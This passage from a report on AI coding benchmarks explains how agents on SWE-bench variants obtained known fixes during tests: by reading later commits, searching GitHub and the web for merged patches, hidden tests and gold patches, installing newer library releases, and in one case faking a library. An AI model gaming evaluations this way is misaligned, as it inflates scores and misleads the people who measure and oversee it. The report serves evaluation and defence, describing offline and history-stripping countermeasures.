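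The provider therefore doesn't get the answer key, but it does get its own model's attempts, some of which are correct. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 of the 100 tasks. If a provider trained on these records, its next model could have seen a withheld task along with a working solution. The tester has to rely on the provider's promises about how it uses the data and usually can't check them.

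Testers can limit which tasks they send to a model's developer. Deng and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify agents' failures, but only on the public set, to avoid leaking the commercial tasks. They also ran open models on their own machines, which keeps tasks entirely away from the models' developers but is only possible with models that testers can download.

### Fixes that agents find during a test

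A knowledge cutoff doesn't stop an agent from looking up fixes during a test, and these lookups can distort a comparison of scores from before and after the cutoff. If the agent can find fixes for new bugs as easily as for old ones, its score may not fall after the cutoff even if memory was helping it on the old bugs.

Agents could find fixes in SWE-bench's own test environment because some copies of the projects still contained later commits. In 2025, users noticed agents reading them. Members of the SWE-bench team said on Hacker News that their code for removing the commits had not worked and that they had corrected it. One wrote that the flaw had affected "a tiny fraction" of runs. A reader pointed out that the team had done only a quick search and had no automatic way to check past runs.

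Early measurements suggested that successful lookups were rare. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that CAISI used a language model to search its old logs and had people confirm what it found. Across five models and 498 Verified tasks, CAISI found two successes that relied on newer code, both by OpenAI's o3. This is about 0.1% of the runs, which CAISI treats as a lower bound. In some runs o3 read the current code on GitHub, and in others it installed the library's latest release, which contained the fix. Claude Opus 4 saw some later commits, but never the fix for its task.

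Agents looked up fixes far more often in later tests. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an experiment by Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer. A language model reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web, and in 9% it took the fix from the project's history. One agent found a copy of a SWE-bench task online with the hidden tests and gold patch.

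Cursor then removed the project history, restricted internet access and ran the tests again:

| Benchmark | Model | Usual setup | Restricted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
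| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max effort) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The restrictions changed the ranking as well as the scores. On the multilingual benchmark, Composer 2.5 scored higher than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the usual setup but lower than both in the restricted one.

Looking up fixes raised the score by much less than the number of lookups would suggest. Jain reports that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro, or about 55% of all tasks, used a retrieved fix. Without lookups, its score fell by only 14 points. The model could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without help, although some of its unaided fixes may have come from memory.

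*SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives a similar estimate. One leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them after the team blocked GitHub. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points on the full set of 731 tasks. Some of those failures may be due to chance, since an agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks in every run.

How often agents look for fixes also depends on the model and its instructions. Jain found more attempts when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. In the tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Claude Opus 5 had open internet access but downloaded the task's own repository in only 25 of 642 runs. Cursor's large effects therefore don't apply to every score on these benchmarks.

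Using private code doesn't stop an agent from looking up the fix if it can access the company's systems. Superconductor, a software company, built tests from its own codebase and caught agents searching its GitHub records for the merged fix. It now removes the later history before each test and blocks direct web access.

To keep agents from seeing fixes in a repository's history, Superconductor and Epoch AI delete only the later commits, so agents can still read the older ones that a programmer would normally consult. Cursor hides the entire history until grading, which is simpler but also removes information that agents could legitimately use.

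Network limits also vary. Cursor still allows downloads from package registries, so an agent might get a fix by installing a newer release, as o3 did. CAISI has moved its coding tests fully offline. ExpertCrowd-SWE also runs fully offline, with the necessary packages installed beforehand. The protocol for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* lets the agent's machine contact only the model. It also applies each finished patch to a clean copy of the project before grading, because some agents that couldn't download a library had made a fake one outside their patch.

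A repair to a benchmark protects only the copies that include it. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a page by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes agents finding fixes in the project history and on the web. The center corrected its own copy but warned that the official copy in Harbor, a widely used testing framework, might still have the flaws. Two testers can therefore report scores for the same model on the same 731 tasks even though only one has blocked access to the fixes.
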